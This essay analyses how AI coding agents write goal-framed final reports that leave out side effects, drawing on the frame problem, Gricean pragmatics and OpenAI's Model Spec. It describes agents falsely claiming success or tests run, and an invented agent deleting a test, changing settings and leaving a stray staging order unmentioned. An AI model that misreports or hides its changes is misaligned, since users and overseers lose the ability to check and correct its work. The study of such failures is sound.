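# Goal-Framed and State-Framed Reports by AI Agents

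## The report an agent gives at the end of a task

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by calling tools, which let it edit files, run programs, change settings and send messages. When it stops, it writes the user a final report. The agent usually states in this report whether the request succeeded, but it seldom lists everything it changed along the way. Every sentence can therefore be true even if the report omits a deleted file or a changed setting.

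Definitions of "agent" vary, but most include a goal. The software developer Simon Willison defines an agent as something that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) uses the word for software that plans and acts on its own, using tools, to accomplish what a user wants, and excludes programs that only auto-complete code.

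### The loop and the log

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and the coding agent Claude Code, describes the loop in its documentation with an example. A user types "Fix the failing tests in auth.ts". The software around the model sends it this prompt, along with a system prompt (standing instructions from whoever built the product), a list of available tools and any earlier conversation. The model replies with text, a request to use a tool, or both. The software runs the tool and returns the result to the model, and the cycle repeats.

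In the example, the model runs the tests and gets three failures. It reads two files, edits one of them and runs the tests again, and all three pass. It then replies, "Fixed the auth bug, all three tests pass now." This reply is the final report, and it ends the loop because it contains no tool request. GitHub documents the same structure for its command-line agent, where an event log records each call to the model and a text answer without a tool request ends the loop. The basic loop does not compare the final report with the earlier tool calls.

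*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) distinguishes three records of an agent's session: the plan the agent states, the log of the tool calls it executes, and the report it writes at the end. The agent writes the plan and the report, while the surrounding software logs each call as it happens. Because the agent doesn't write the log, the log is useful for checking the plan and the report.

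An action log records what an agent did, which can differ from what it changed. The environment state is everything the agent's actions can alter, including files, settings, running processes, databases, sent messages and accounts. The change set is every difference between that state before the task and after it. Reading a file adds a line to the log but nothing to the change set. Creating a temporary file and then deleting it adds two lines to the log and also leaves the change set as it was. One short command, however, can change a great deal. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He et al., 2026) describes a session in which an agent ran a standard command to install packages and later reported that this had generated a new file. The log showed that the file had been absent beforehand and that the installation had succeeded, but no entry showed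 the file itself. The researchers accepted the claim as the command's normal effect, while their automated detector flagged it for lack of confirmation. Both reactions are reasonable, and the disagreement shows that even a complete log leaves some of the change set to inference.

Just before it reports, an agent often moves its changes out of its immediate workspace. In *SWE-chat* (2026), a collection of sessions that real developers recorded with coding agents, the final tool call before the agent's text is most often a command to git or GitHub, which programmers use to save and share versions of their code. So by the time the user starts reading, the agent may already have saved its work to the project's history or sent it to a server that other people use.

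### Why the report is often all the user reads

Many users don't open the log, though they could. Dhanorkar and her co-authors interviewed 17 experienced developers, who rarely watched an agent while it worked and often skimmed its outputs and change summaries afterwards. One said, "The only thing that matters is the end: what did you do?" But another reads and approves every line of code, because colleagues make decisions that depend on knowing exactly how it works. The developers tended to give agents small tasks, which the researchers suggest is one reason they felt little need to watch.

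Some products accommodate users who only skim an agent's work. Claude Code has an optional view that, according to Anthropic, shows only the user's last prompt, a one-line summary of the tool calls with counts of edited lines, and the final response. Users can open the full transcript with one keystroke. Developers building their own applications on the same software can handle only the final result, in which case their users may never see a tool call.

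Access to the log helps less than one might expect, because people read it selectively. Participants in the study behind *From Watching to Steering* (2026) had an interface built for inspecting what a coding agent had done. They typically began with the conversation, used an overview to find the work that interested them, and opened the details only there. Some cared mainly about the outcome and others checked the trace often, but people generally came to it with a specific question. Someone reading this way is likely to miss a change the agent never mentioned, because they have no reason to ask about it.

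The reader may also be another agent. When a Claude Code agent delegates part of its work to a subagent, it receives only the subagent's final response. Anthropic recommends this because it saves space in the delegating agent's context, the limited amount of text the model can work with at once. The drawback is that the delegating agent starts its next step from a summary.

### Seven changes and two sentences

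An invented example makes the gap easier to see. A user asks a coding agent to "make the checkout test pass". The test belongs to an online shop and checks the total a customer pays. The agent works for a while and leaves seven changes behind:

| Change | Would a list of file edits show it? | Does the report mention it? |
|---|---|---|
| Edits cart.py | Yes | Yes |
| Edits price.py | Yes | No |
| Upgrades a library | In part: the new version number, perhaps not the new code | No |
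| Deletes another test | Yes | No |
| Changes a payment timeout | Yes, if the setting is in a project file | No |
| Leaves a database process running | No | No |
| Leaves a test order in a shared staging database | No | No |

(A staging database belongs to a trial copy of the shop, where the team tries things out before customers see them.)

The agent then reports: "The checkout test now passes. I fixed a rounding error in cart.py."

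Both sentences are true. In this invented case, the test failed before and passes now, and the agent did fix a rounding error in cart.py. A user who reran the test and opened cart.py would find what the agent described, but would still know about only one change in seven. A report's change coverage is the share of the changes that it mentions, here about 14 per cent. The figure depends on how one counts, since a library upgrade can replace hundreds of files but is listed above as a single change, though the report is incomplete by any sensible count.

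The user's request contains a goal condition, which the final state must meet for the request to count as fulfilled. Here the condition is that the checkout test passes. The request contains no frame condition, which would specify what may change and that everything else must stay as it was. "Make the checkout test pass, and touch nothing except cart.py" would have had one. Without a frame condition, it is partly a matter of interpretation which changes are side effects, meaning changes the user did not ask for. The edit to cart.py is clearly a means of making the test pass, and the edit to price.py and the library upgrade might be too. It is harder to see the deleted test, the leftover process or the stray order that way. A side effect need not be harmful (the upgrade may have closed a security hole), but a user who doesn't know about it cannot judge whether it is.

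The agent's two sentences are a goal-framed report, which is organized around whether the request was fulfilled. The report includes the edit to cart.py because that edit explains the success. A state-framed report would be organized around what the agent changed. It would list all seven changes, requested or not, and give the test result as one fact among them.

### Three faults that look alike

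The agent that wrote the checkout report didn't lie, and it knew what it was doing, though users who discover the deleted test a week later may well say otherwise. It matters which fault a report has, because each fault calls for a different check.

An agent can falsely claim success, for example by writing that the checkout test passes when it still fails. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, calls this "false success", where the agent asserts completion but the environment state shows otherwise. Yang and colleagues describe a real case where an agent pushed a fix and announced that production, the live system, was "deployed and healthy". The healthy result was genuine, but the code version listed in it was an older one. The old process was still running, and the new build had not started.

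*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) defines overclaiming as asserting, in the final response, an action or a level of completion that evidence in the agent's own context contradicts. An agent overclaims, for example, when it claims to have read a file it never opened. Anyone with the log can apply this definition without guessing the agent's intent. An agent can overclaim even when its work is correct.

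An agent can also act on a false belief about what its own action did. (Here "belief" means only what the agent's later text and actions take for granted.) Suppose the checkout agent runs a command to shut down the database process. The command returns no error but the process keeps running, and the agent writes "I stopped the database". The log would seem to support this sentence, and only a check of the running processes would show that it is false. Yang and colleagues open their paper with a real case of this kind. A user reported that database tables were missing. The agent added calls to a routine that was supposed to create them and explained that the tables would now exist in time. It had made the edit, but the routine discarded every block of database commands because each block began with a comment. The agent re-examined the routine and found the cause only after the user had restarted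 the server, met the same errors and objected.

These two faults are hard to tell apart from the outside. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found a report of "All tests pass" in a session where the agent had only searched through test files and had never run a test. The report contradicts the log, but they note that in such cases the agent may well have believed it had reached the state it described. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) sorts user-reported failures by subject matter instead of cause, with separate categories for misrepresented actions (679 cases) and a misrepresented state of the local environment (213 cases). In either case, the report contains a false statement that a sufficiently careful fact-checker could find.

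Everything in the checkout report is true, but the agent leaves out things that happened. Checking each sentence for accuracy would not reveal the omissions. To find them, a reader has to go through the change set and look for entries missing from the report. This discussion concerns reports that are true but incomplete, and covers the two kinds of falsehood only where they bear on such reports. A single report can have all three faults.

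Much of the research on agents' reports doesn't quite cover this fault. Yang and colleagues define unfaithful reporting as false or unsupported claims, so the checkout report would count as faithful, though they warn that rewarding agents merely for avoiding false claims favors omission. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) has one category for agents that misreport the status of their work and another for agents that act beyond the scope of the request. Deleting the second test could count as acting beyond the scope, but failing to mention the deletion fits neither category. The study also counts a problem only when a developer objects in the conversation, so it would miss a deletion the developer hadn't noticed. Smyth and colleagues do have a category called omission, but it covers agents that skip some of the files they were supposed to review and don't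 disclose the gap. The checkout agent failed to disclose something it had done.

"Goal-framed" and "state-framed" are therefore descriptive labels rather than established research categories, and few studies measure framing directly. Neither label implies that a report is good or bad. Anthropic's one-line report about auth.ts is goal-framed and leaves out almost nothing, because the agent changed only one file and that change was the fix. A state-framed report can contain errors, or make the one change that matters hard to find among four hundred file names.

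The closest large-scale measurement comes from Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, who found that reports in real coding sessions referred to about one action in eleven. But they counted actions rather than changes. An agent that read fifty files, edited two and reported both edits would have reported every change while leaving out 96 per cent of its actions.

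## Why an answer about the goal leaves other changes out

The checkout agent mentioned one of its seven changes. This may be partly because a goal describes very little of the state that an agent leaves behind. The omission may also partly reflect the way people talk, since someone who has carried out a request usually replies about little else.

### Thirty-two ways to pass one test

A goal condition divides the states in which the agent could stop into those that pass and those that fail. The agent succeeds if it stops in any state that passes, and usually a great many states do.

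Suppose the fix required the edits to both cart.py and price.py, and the test did not depend on the other five changes (the library upgrade, the deleted test, the payment timeout, the leftover process and the stray order). Suppose also that the agent could have made any of those five without the others. There are then 2^5 = 32 possible final states, depending on which of the five it made. The checkout test passes in all of them, so a user can't tell from "The checkout test now passes" which one they have. To find out, they need the answers to five more yes-or-no questions.

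In a real task, some changes may depend on others. If the upgrade forced the change to the timeout, for example, the count would be lower than 32. But that figure covers only the changes this agent made. The agent could have altered thousands of other files and settings without affecting the test, and each independent change doubles the number of states in which the test passes. A true statement about the goal therefore rules out almost nothing about the rest of the machine.

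Change coverage has a simple formula. If C is the change set and R is the set of changes that the report mentions, then

change coverage = |R ∩ C| / |C|

where the bars count the members of a set and ∩ picks out the members that two sets share. For the checkout report this is 1/7. An agent can't raise its score by reporting changes it never made, because those are not in C. If the agent changed nothing, the formula has no value.

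If a report mentions every change that served the goal and no others, its coverage is k/(k + s), where k is the number of those changes and s is the number of side effects. A complete account of how the checkout test came to pass would have named cart.py and price.py and still covered only 2/7 of the changes, or 29 per cent. With no side effects, coverage would be 100 per cent, so how much goal framing leaves out depends on how much the agent did beyond the goal. The formula's weakness is that it counts every change equally. A report that omitted only the deleted test would score 6/7, but most developers would still be angry about the omission.

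### "And nothing else"

In the 1960s, AI researchers trying to write programs that could logically deduce the effects of actions ran into a related difficulty, known as the frame problem. Telling the program what each action changed was not enough. If a program is told that a block is red and that someone has moved it, it cannot deduce that the block is still red, because the description of moving doesn't mention color. John McCarthy's working notes in the SAILDART archive (1980) include an axiom for this case: after a move, everything has the color it had before. But someone has to write such an axiom for every action and every fact the action leaves unchanged. With 20 actions and 500 facts, that could mean close to 10,000 statements, nearly all of them about what an action doesn't change.

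The usual solution is to assume that anything not mentioned stays the same. McCarthy's notes give the version behind STRIPS, an early planning program: "nothing changes except what is said to change". In 1980, Raymond Reiter proposed a similar logical rule, under which facts persist by default. According to Lifschitz's *The Dramatic True Story of the Frame Default*, the rule remained "untested and suspect" for years, until work on logic programming and satisfiability solvers vindicated it.

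The convention works in a planner because the programmer has listed what each action changes. Readers of a goal-framed report have no such list. If they apply the convention, they will conclude that the other six things did not change.

Programmers who write formal specifications have the same trouble. A standard specification gives a precondition, which must hold before a procedure runs, and a postcondition, which must hold afterwards. In *"And nothing else"* (1993), Borgida, Mylopoulos and Reiter collected cases where such specifications grow long and hard to change. They traced the problem to the lack of any way to express that a procedure changes nothing else, which is the purpose of a frame condition.

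The tutorial for OpenJML, a tool that checks Java programs against specifications written in a language called JML, includes an example in which a program sets two counters to zero and then calls a procedure that adds one to the first. The procedure's specification has a postcondition, that counter1 is now one higher than before, but no frame condition. The tool can prove that counter1 is 1 after the call, but not that counter2 is still 0, even though the procedure never touches counter2. This is because the tool relies on the specification when it checks the call, and the specification doesn't rule out a change to counter2. Once the programmer adds the frame condition "assignable counter1", both proofs succeed. A user who reads only a goal-framed report is in much the same position as the tool without the frame condition, because the report doesn't rule out other changes.

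The checkout request, in a simplified version of this notation, looks like this:

```
task FixCheckout
  ensures   checkoutTest passes
```

With a frame condition it becomes:

```
task FixCheckout
  modifies  cart.py, price.py
  ensures   checkoutTest passes
```

The "modifies" line rules out the five extra changes and leaves only one of the 32 final states, but it does not restrict what the agent writes inside the two files. An agent could satisfy both lines by rewriting cart.py to detect the test and return the expected total. Because a frame condition limits only where an agent may act, the user still has to judge the changes it made there.

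Languages differ on what a specification without a frame condition permits. In JML, it allows the procedure to change anything. In Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, a method with no "modifies" clause may not modify any existing object, according to Dafny's *Specifications* chapter. Either rule is workable because programmers can look it up. A user who types "make the checkout test pass" has no rule to look up and can't sensibly mean either of these, because Dafny's would forbid the fix and JML's would allow the agent to wipe the database. The user presumably means something like "change what you need to", which leaves the agent to decide what it needs to change.

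Dafny forbids a method to write to a protected location even if the method later restores the old value, whereas some other tools forbid only a net change. Similarly, an action log includes a change that was later undone, while a change set leaves it out. Dafny also lets a method modify any object it has created. This is reasonable inside a program, because a new object that nothing else refers to cannot affect the caller. It would be a bad rule for an agent, because a database process that the agent starts and leaves running is also new, yet keeps using memory after the task ends. A frame condition for an agent therefore has to cover what the agent may create as well as what it may alter.

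### From a request to a question

An agent that knows about all seven changes could list them, so logic alone doesn't determine what it writes. Explaining why it might mention only the goal requires a theory of what people leave out when they talk to each other.

The best-known theory comes from the philosopher H. P. Grice. In *Logic and Conversation*, Grice (1975) argued that conversation is normally cooperative, and that participants expect each other to contribute what its purpose requires. He divided this expectation into maxims. The maxims of quantity are to be as informative as the current purposes of the exchange require, and no more. The maxim of relation is "Be relevant". Other maxims concern truth and clarity. Grice compared conversation to mending a car with a helper. If you need four screws, you expect the helper to hand you four, not two or six.

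Grice admitted that relevance was hard to define. Roberts (2012) defines it precisely in *Information structure in discourse*, using a framework first circulated in 1996. In this framework, speakers take up questions and try to answer them, and the one they are currently addressing is the question under discussion. An assertion is relevant if it at least partly answers that question, meaning it rules out at least one of the possible complete answers. Suppose Mary could have invited only Alice and Grace. "Who did Mary invite?" then has four complete answers: both, only Alice, only Grace, or nobody. "Mary didn't invite Grace" rules out two of them, so it is relevant.

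Roberts mostly sets commands aside but notes that a hearer who accepts one becomes committed to trying to make the corresponding statement true. On this account, an agent that accepts "make the checkout test pass" is committed to trying to make the statement "the checkout test passes" true. When the agent stops, the obvious open question is whether the test now passes. This last step is a small extension of Roberts's account, which does not discuss reports on completed requests.

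"Does the checkout test pass?" has two possible answers, and all 32 final states fall under "yes". The sentence "I also deleted another test" doesn't help decide between yes and no, so it is irrelevant under Roberts's definition. If the user had instead asked "What did you change?", with the seven changes as candidates, there would be 2^7 = 128 complete answers. The sentence about the deleted test would rule out half of them, so it would be relevant. On this account, a goal-framed report and a state-framed report can both be cooperative answers to different questions.

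The account is too simple as it stands. The agent's second sentence, about the rounding error in cart.py, doesn't help to decide whether the test passes. It answers "How did you do it?", which nobody asked. Agha and Warstadt (2020) raise a more general objection. They point out that Roberts's definition counts a reply to a yes-or-no question as relevant only if it settles the question completely, yet "If it rains" is a relevant reply to "Should we cancel the picnic?" Similarly, an agent could write that the test passes as long as nobody reverses the library upgrade, which would be a relevant reply to "Is it done?" and would also disclose a change.

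### What a cooperative speaker adds

People routinely say more than a yes-or-no question requires. In *Overinformative Question Answering by Humans and Machines*, Tsvilodub, Franke and colleagues (2023) had participants play roles such as a bartender whose café serves iced coffee, soda and Chardonnay. When a customer asked for iced tea, participants most often said no and offered the iced coffee, and they seldom listed every drink. In a second experiment, the researchers kept the same options but changed the situation so that the customer had a different reason for asking, and participants changed what they offered to suit. Only 8 per cent of the answers mentioned no alternative or other solution, and 3 per cent listed everything.

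A cooperative speaker works out what the other person is trying to do and adds what helps. The user in the checkout example presumably wants a shop that charges customers correctly, and the test is a means to that. Grice also wrote that "information, like money, is often given without the giver's knowing" how the recipient will use it. If a detail would let the hearer answer many different further questions, the speaker should presumably include it.

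By this standard, the agent should have mentioned the deleted test even though nobody asked about it. The user would need that information to explain why the project has one test fewer, or to judge whether another feature still works. The report should also include the library upgrade and the payment timeout, which could explain failed payments next week. The stray order belongs there too, because it matters to colleagues who use the staging database. The case for including the leftover process is less clear, because it may do no harm and disappear at the next restart. A new timestamp on a temporary file would not need to be reported. Grice's theory explains why a report would begin with the goal and omit trivia, but it doesn't justify the two sentences the agent wrote.

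It also explains why those sentences mislead. Hearers who assume that a speaker is cooperating draw conclusions from what the speaker leaves out. In one of Grice's examples, a traveler asks where a friend lives, hears "Somewhere in the South of France", and concludes that the speaker doesn't know which town. Similarly, a user who reads about one edit to cart.py, and assumes that the agent would have mentioned anything else important, concludes that there was nothing else. Grice called such an inference an implicature and observed that it can be false even when the speaker's words are true. An agent could block the inference by adding "I made other changes, which are in the log". Users who have learned to expect omissions may not draw it at all.

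None of this shows that an agent should list every change. Grice questioned the maxim against saying too much, since an overlong answer might only waste time. But he also saw that extra information can raise side issues or lead hearers to look for a point that isn't there. A user who reads about the database process might wonder what it has to do with rounding. The most plausible argument for a full list is that the agent is a poor judge of which changes matter to the user.

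A little evidence on that point comes from *Integrating Neural and Symbolic Components in a Model of Pragmatic Question-Answering*, a 2025 paper that compared the goals that people and language models attribute to someone who asks, for example, about veggie pizza. When they named specific goals, the models were less likely than people to mention anyone else, such as a friend who would eat the pizza. Questions about pizza are very different from work on a shared staging database, but an agent that tends to overlook third parties would probably also undervalue a change that affects only the user's colleagues.

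### Whether agents omit changes for this reason

These theories explain why a goal-framed report is a natural reply to a request that names a goal. They can't show that language models write such reports for that reason, and the bartender experiment gives some reason to doubt it. Tsvilodub and colleagues gave the same situations to GPT-3, a model that OpenAI released in 2020. In the second experiment, it listed every available option in 42 per cent of its answers, against 3 per cent for people, which is the opposite fault to the checkout agent's. When the researchers put one worked example in the prompt, the figure fell to zero. GPT-3 is long obsolete, but the result is a reason to be wary of inferring how a model behaves from a theory of human conversation, particularly when one example can change its behaviour so much.

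An agent may also omit a change because it has lost track of it. *ProRAC* (2025) describes a method in which a language model works through a series of actions and updates its description of the world after each one. The models sometimes changed the descriptions of objects that an action had not affected, or failed to update those of objects that it had, errors the paper connects with the frame problem. They also missed indirect effects. In one case, a model recorded that a block was clear once it was on the table, but not that another block was now clear as well. An agent with this weakness might upgrade a library and fail to track what else the upgrade replaced.

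Asking the agent "What did you change?" after the same work could help distinguish the two explanations. If it left out the deleted test because it took the question to be "Is it done?", it should now mention the deletion. If it had lost track of the deletion, it would mention it only if the new question prompted it to go back and check.

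## What users, system prompts and published rules ask agents to report

An agent's instructions come from the user's request, the system prompt supplied by the company that built the product, and any rules for the model's behavior published by the company that trained it. If people ask about the goal in all of these texts but never about other changes, a goal-framed report is more or less what they requested.

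The texts are good evidence of what their writers wanted, but much weaker evidence of why agents write as they do. In the Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, OpenAI (2025) admits that its production models "do not yet fully reflect" the document. Cornelißen (2026) notes in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* that the October 2026 edition makes the same admission. An instruction can even suggest the opposite of how a model behaves, since a company may write "keep it short" into a system prompt because its model tends to ramble. Measuring an instruction's effect requires changing it while keeping the rest of the task the same, as some of the experiments described later do.

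### Wording the request

The table shows four ways the user in the checkout example could have worded the request and how many of the seven changes a direct answer to each would cover.

| Request | What a direct answer covers | Changes covered |
|---|---|---|
| "Make the checkout test pass." | The result, and probably the fix | 1 or 2 |
| "Correct the rounding in cart.py, run the checkout test, and tell me how each step went." | The steps listed | 1, plus any departures the agent mentions |
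| "Make the checkout test pass, then list every file you changed." | Edited and deleted files | Up to 5 |
| "Make the checkout test pass, then list everything that is different from when you started, inside or outside the project." | The change set | 7 |

These counts follow from the wording alone and assume an agent that answers exactly what the user asked.

The second request sets out a procedure, so it invites a report about actions. The agent would say that it corrected the rounding and ran the test, although running a test may change nothing. But the user can compare the work with the procedure. Upgrading a library plainly departs from those two steps, whereas under the first wording it could pass as a way to reach the goal.

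The third request misses the database process and the stray order, though it looks thorough, because neither would appear in a list of file edits. A programmer who asks "What did you change?" may well mean only files, without noticing that this leaves out other changes, and an agent could reasonably take the question that way.

Sometimes the goal is itself a change. In one of the Model Spec's examples, a user asks the assistant to unsubscribe from unread newsletters and delete old promotional emails. An assistant reporting success has to mention the deletions, since the user requested them, but it need not list which emails it deleted. OpenAI also gives the example of a user who says "clean up my desktop" and an assistant that misunderstands and deletes all the files. Because the request was so vague, the assistant could delete the files and then report "I cleaned up your desktop" in good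 faith, without mentioning the deletion.

A vague request also leaves many small decisions to the agent. In its guidance on GPT-6 Astra, a 2026 model, OpenAI describes the model as using available context to "fill in routine gaps" and otherwise asking focused questions. This is sensible, because few users would tolerate a question about every gap. But when the agent fills a gap without asking, the user learns of the decision only from the report or by happening to notice the result. The changed payment timeout could easily be such a decision.

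The timing of the user's request also matters. An agent told at the start to list every difference can record which processes are running, save a copy of the settings, and compare both with the final state. If the user asks only afterwards, the agent has to reconstruct the changes from the conversation, and part of the conversation may be gone. OpenAI explains in the Spec that when a ChatGPT conversation grows too long for the model, the software cuts it down and favors the newest and most relevant material. The user may not know which parts the model can still see. If the agent deleted a test in the first ten minutes of a long session, the record of that deletion could be missing.

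### Instructions the user doesn't see

Most users never read the system prompt, which may have its own requirements for the final report. Codex CLI is the command-line version of OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. The website Tech Dev Notes has a copy of the prompt that Codex CLI used with GPT-5.1, a model that left ChatGPT in March 2026 according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026). The prompt tells the agent to send an update of one or two sentences when it has a "meaningful, important insight" to share. After a long silence, the agent should summarize what it learned. Only the initial plan, changes to the plan and the final recap may be longer.

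This prompt doesn't limit the final report to two sentences, so the checkout agent could have listed all seven changes in its recap without breaking the length rule. The prompt does affect the content of updates during the work, because it directs the agent toward insights and lessons and leaves the agent to judge which are important. An agent that thinks the leftover process is trivial has no reason under these instructions to mention it in an update.

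Another copy of a Codex CLI prompt, at Tech Dev Notes, includes instructions to format the final message so that results are "easy to scan". Under its separate instructions for code reviews, the agent should first list the problems it found, in order of severity, and summarize the changes "only as a secondary detail". That order suits a review, because the person asking wants to know what is wrong with code they can already see, but it would suit a report on the agent's own edits less well.

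The review instructions also require an agent that finds no problems to say so explicitly and mention any remaining risks or gaps in testing. A similar instruction would be useful for edits, such as "If you changed nothing beyond the fix, state this explicitly." The user would then have an assurance that goal-framed reports normally lack, and mistakes would be easier to catch. The checkout agent's two sentences contradict nothing in its log, but if it had added "I changed nothing else," anyone with the log could have identified the overclaim.

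Short reports make more sense if the user can see the work some other way. OpenAI's *Prompting* says that when Codex runs on the user's own machine, "you can see what changes and use your existing tools". A sandbox, which restricts what the agent's commands can reach, also reduces the risk of unwanted changes outside the workspace. These are fair reasons to omit routine edits from the final report, but not the leftover process or the stray order.

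The agent may not know whether the user can see any of its work. OpenAI points out in the Spec that when developers build their own products on its models, the model can't even tell whether there is an end user separate from the developer. A one-line report might reach a programmer who has every edit open on the screen, or a customer who has no other information about the work.

OpenAI's prompts may also influence agents that other companies build. In a guide for GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model from February 2026, OpenAI recommends its open-source Codex CLI as the best reference implementation. It also advises developers to start from its standard Codex-Max prompt if they can. Developers who do so also adopt its rules for final messages, perhaps without having thought about them.

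OpenAI's release notes suggest that it was trying to correct long answers, at least in chat, so instructions like these may not be the reason reports are short. In May 2026, OpenAI announced that an update to GPT-5.5 Instant would produce fewer "overly long or bullet-heavy responses". That October it made GPT-6 more concise for some ChatGPT users, according to a note reposted in Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026). Neither update was for coding agents, but a general preference against bullets would still discourage a list of seven changes.

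### OpenAI's rule on side effects

In September 2025, OpenAI added a principle titled "Control and communicate side effects" to its Model Spec, which applies across the company's products. In the release note, OpenAI summarized the principle as a requirement to "minimize and disclose irreversible actions", prefer reversible approaches, and cause as little disruption as possible.

The fuller text, in the edition of October 2025, rests on two ideas. The assistant should tailor its actions narrowly to the objective, and it should minimize "bad surprises", meaning unexpected and lasting harm from actions that the user might not have meant to allow. OpenAI gives a list of side effects:

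- spending money, for example on tickets
- sending emails
- deleting files on the user's computer
- modifying external documents
- making tool requests that contain sensitive user data
- expanding permissions to systems or data
- delegating work to a subagent, which may have side effects of its own
- generating text, which may cost the user time and money

OpenAI uses "side effect" more broadly than usual. Its list includes buying a ticket, even though the user may have asked for it. The last item also gives an agent a reason to keep its report short, since a long report takes time to read and costs money to produce.

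Most of the section is about control, despite the word "communicate" in its title. The call to document actions comes in a list of precautions for an agent that is planning something irreversible. The agent might back up the current state first, try a dry run, or keep its work understandable to people with the authority to intervene. It might also document "executed actions clearly" and outline how to reverse them or limit the damage. An agent that did this well would tell the user both what it changed and how to undo it.

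OpenAI connects these precautions to irreversible steps and introduces them with "may include", so documentation is one option among several. It also does not say that the documentation must appear in the final report, so an agent could document its actions by writing everything to a file that the user never opens.

In the checkout example, the rule would probably cover the stray order, because the agent may lack the access to remove it. The deleted test is a harder case, because deleting files is on OpenAI's list but the programmer can usually restore a test from the project's history. Anyone can easily reverse the timeout change, the library upgrade and the leftover process. An agent could therefore follow the letter of the rule and leave most of the seven changes out of its report. This is a weakness of the rule, because users can't reverse changes they don't know about.

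Elsewhere in the Spec, OpenAI sets a standard that suits reports better. For execution errors, where the assistant understands the task but carries it out badly, it recommends giving users "the information they need to make their own informed decisions". By that standard, the report should mention the missing test and the new timeout, even if they are easy to reverse.

The section's two examples don't settle how an agent should report its changes, because neither includes a report written after the agent has made one. In the email example, the good response comes before the agent has done anything. The assistant warns that deletions could be hard to undo, offers to show the user the list of newsletters first, and proposes archiving the promotional emails. In the other example, a website prompts the assistant to put a user's social security number into a web address, and the good response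 is to look for a better source.

### One sentence about a memory leak

The preceding section, on acting within an agreed scope of autonomy, does include an example of such a report. A user has connected ChatGPT to a coding application, turned on an option that applies edits automatically, and asked it to fix a memory leak in an image-processing function. After the edits appear in the user's editor, the assistant reports in one sentence that it has updated the function to release a temporary image once it is no longer in use.

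OpenAI labels this response compliant. The report is goal-framed because it mentions only the change that fixes the leak and doesn't say whether the assistant changed anything else. But the example is weak evidence of what OpenAI wants from reports. It is meant to show that a product's design can establish what an agent may do. The sentence ends in an ellipsis, so a full message might have continued. The user can also see the edits as they are made, and if the assistant changed only that function, one sentence covered everything.

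The more useful part of the scope section requires the agent and the user to share an understanding, before the work starts, of which sub-goals the agent may pursue, which side effects are acceptable, and when it must stop and ask. Together these come close to a frame condition. OpenAI suggests a record with fields for the permitted tools, the deadline, the maximum cost, restrictions on tools and further details, so that the platform can enforce and audit the agreement. In another example, a user wants the assistant to book a business trip to London, and the assistant first confirms the dates, a budget of $4,000 and the use of the user's saved travel account.

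OpenAI recommends a semi-structured format for stating what an agent may do, but has the agent report what it did in prose at the end of the task. If the agent also filled in a record of what it had spent, altered and left running, a program could compare that record with the permissions and flag any difference. The user would then not have to rely on the agent's judgment of what was worth mentioning.

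### The 2026 edition and Claude's constitution

OpenAI published a new edition of the Spec on October 29, 2026. The announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, connects the revision with models that "take more consequential actions in the world". One of the new edition's five underlying values is honesty and transparency, which *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (Newsroom America, 2026) describes as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. The checkout agent's report would count as truthful, so the value helps only if OpenAI takes "transparency" to require more than truthfulness.

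A new section on human oversight goes further and requires the model to make errors and risks visible, as Cornelißen reports. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026), which compares the old and new editions, adds that the model must make its actions legible and flag any evidence of misalignment. An agent that followed these rules would mention the deleted test, because the deletion leaves the shop less protected against future bugs. It could still leave out a harmless side effect.

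OpenAI has lowered the authority of the rule on side effects. Each part of the Spec has a level, and in 2025 this rule was at the root level, which no system prompt or user could override. Mowshowitz quotes the changelog entry that makes it a user-level principle. He reports that Claude Opus saw no functional change, given what users could already do, but he still regrets the demotion. Under a related rule that does have root authority in the new edition, the model should treat its side effects as real, even when it seems to be in a test, unless someone explicitly instructs otherwise.

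Mowshowitz also complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so are little help with hard cases. Reports on completed work could supply some hard cases. An agent should obviously admit to emptying a database, but it is much less obvious whether it should mention a harmless process to a user who asked for brevity. A worked example of the second case would help.

Anthropic's equivalent document for its Claude models is a constitution. Mowshowitz contrasts its emphasis on character and virtue with the Spec's "rules of action", and thinks the new edition may have widened the difference. A rule can specify what an agent must do and when, such as documenting an irreversible step, and a tester can check whether the agent complied. An appeal to character can apply to cases that no rule covers, such as one stray order in a staging database, but the agent has to recognize that a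 considerate colleague would mention the order.

The Spec's levels also affect what an agent should report when a system prompt requires a short final message. In the 2025 edition, context alone can override a guideline, but only an explicit instruction from a user or developer can override a user-level principle. "Keep the final message brief" doesn't mention side effects, so it presumably leaves the rule in force, and the agent should still mention the deleted test. "Report only whether the task succeeded" is closer to an explicit override. A developer might write that line for a customer-service agent to spare customers details of internal systems, without considering that it would also keep them from learning about a change to their own accounts.

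## What training and evaluation reward in a report

A system prompt can change how an agent writes its final report, but agents learn in training to write one even when no prompt mentions reports. After a model learns to predict ordinary text, developers usually train it further in three stages: they show it examples of requests with good answers, reward it for answers that people prefer, and reward it for completing tasks. Each stage could encourage goal-framed reports, though the evidence is mostly indirect.

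### Examples to imitate

In instruction tuning, a model trains on requests paired with answers and learns to produce similar answers to similar requests. Whoever selects the pairs mainly checks whether each answer fulfills its request, which is the right check for most pairs. For example, translating a text for a user changes nothing outside the conversation, so an answer that supplies the translation leaves nothing out.

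Once the model has tools, this is no longer true. An agent that learned from ordinary conversations to answer the request and stop could easily treat a coding task the same way. Its training examples may also include whole agent sessions that end in reports like "Fixed the auth bug, all three tests pass now." An agent that imitates these would learn to mention the fix and the test result, but it would learn to mention a deleted test only if some of the examples did. This explanation is plausible but hard to check, because the leading AI companies rarely publish their training examples.

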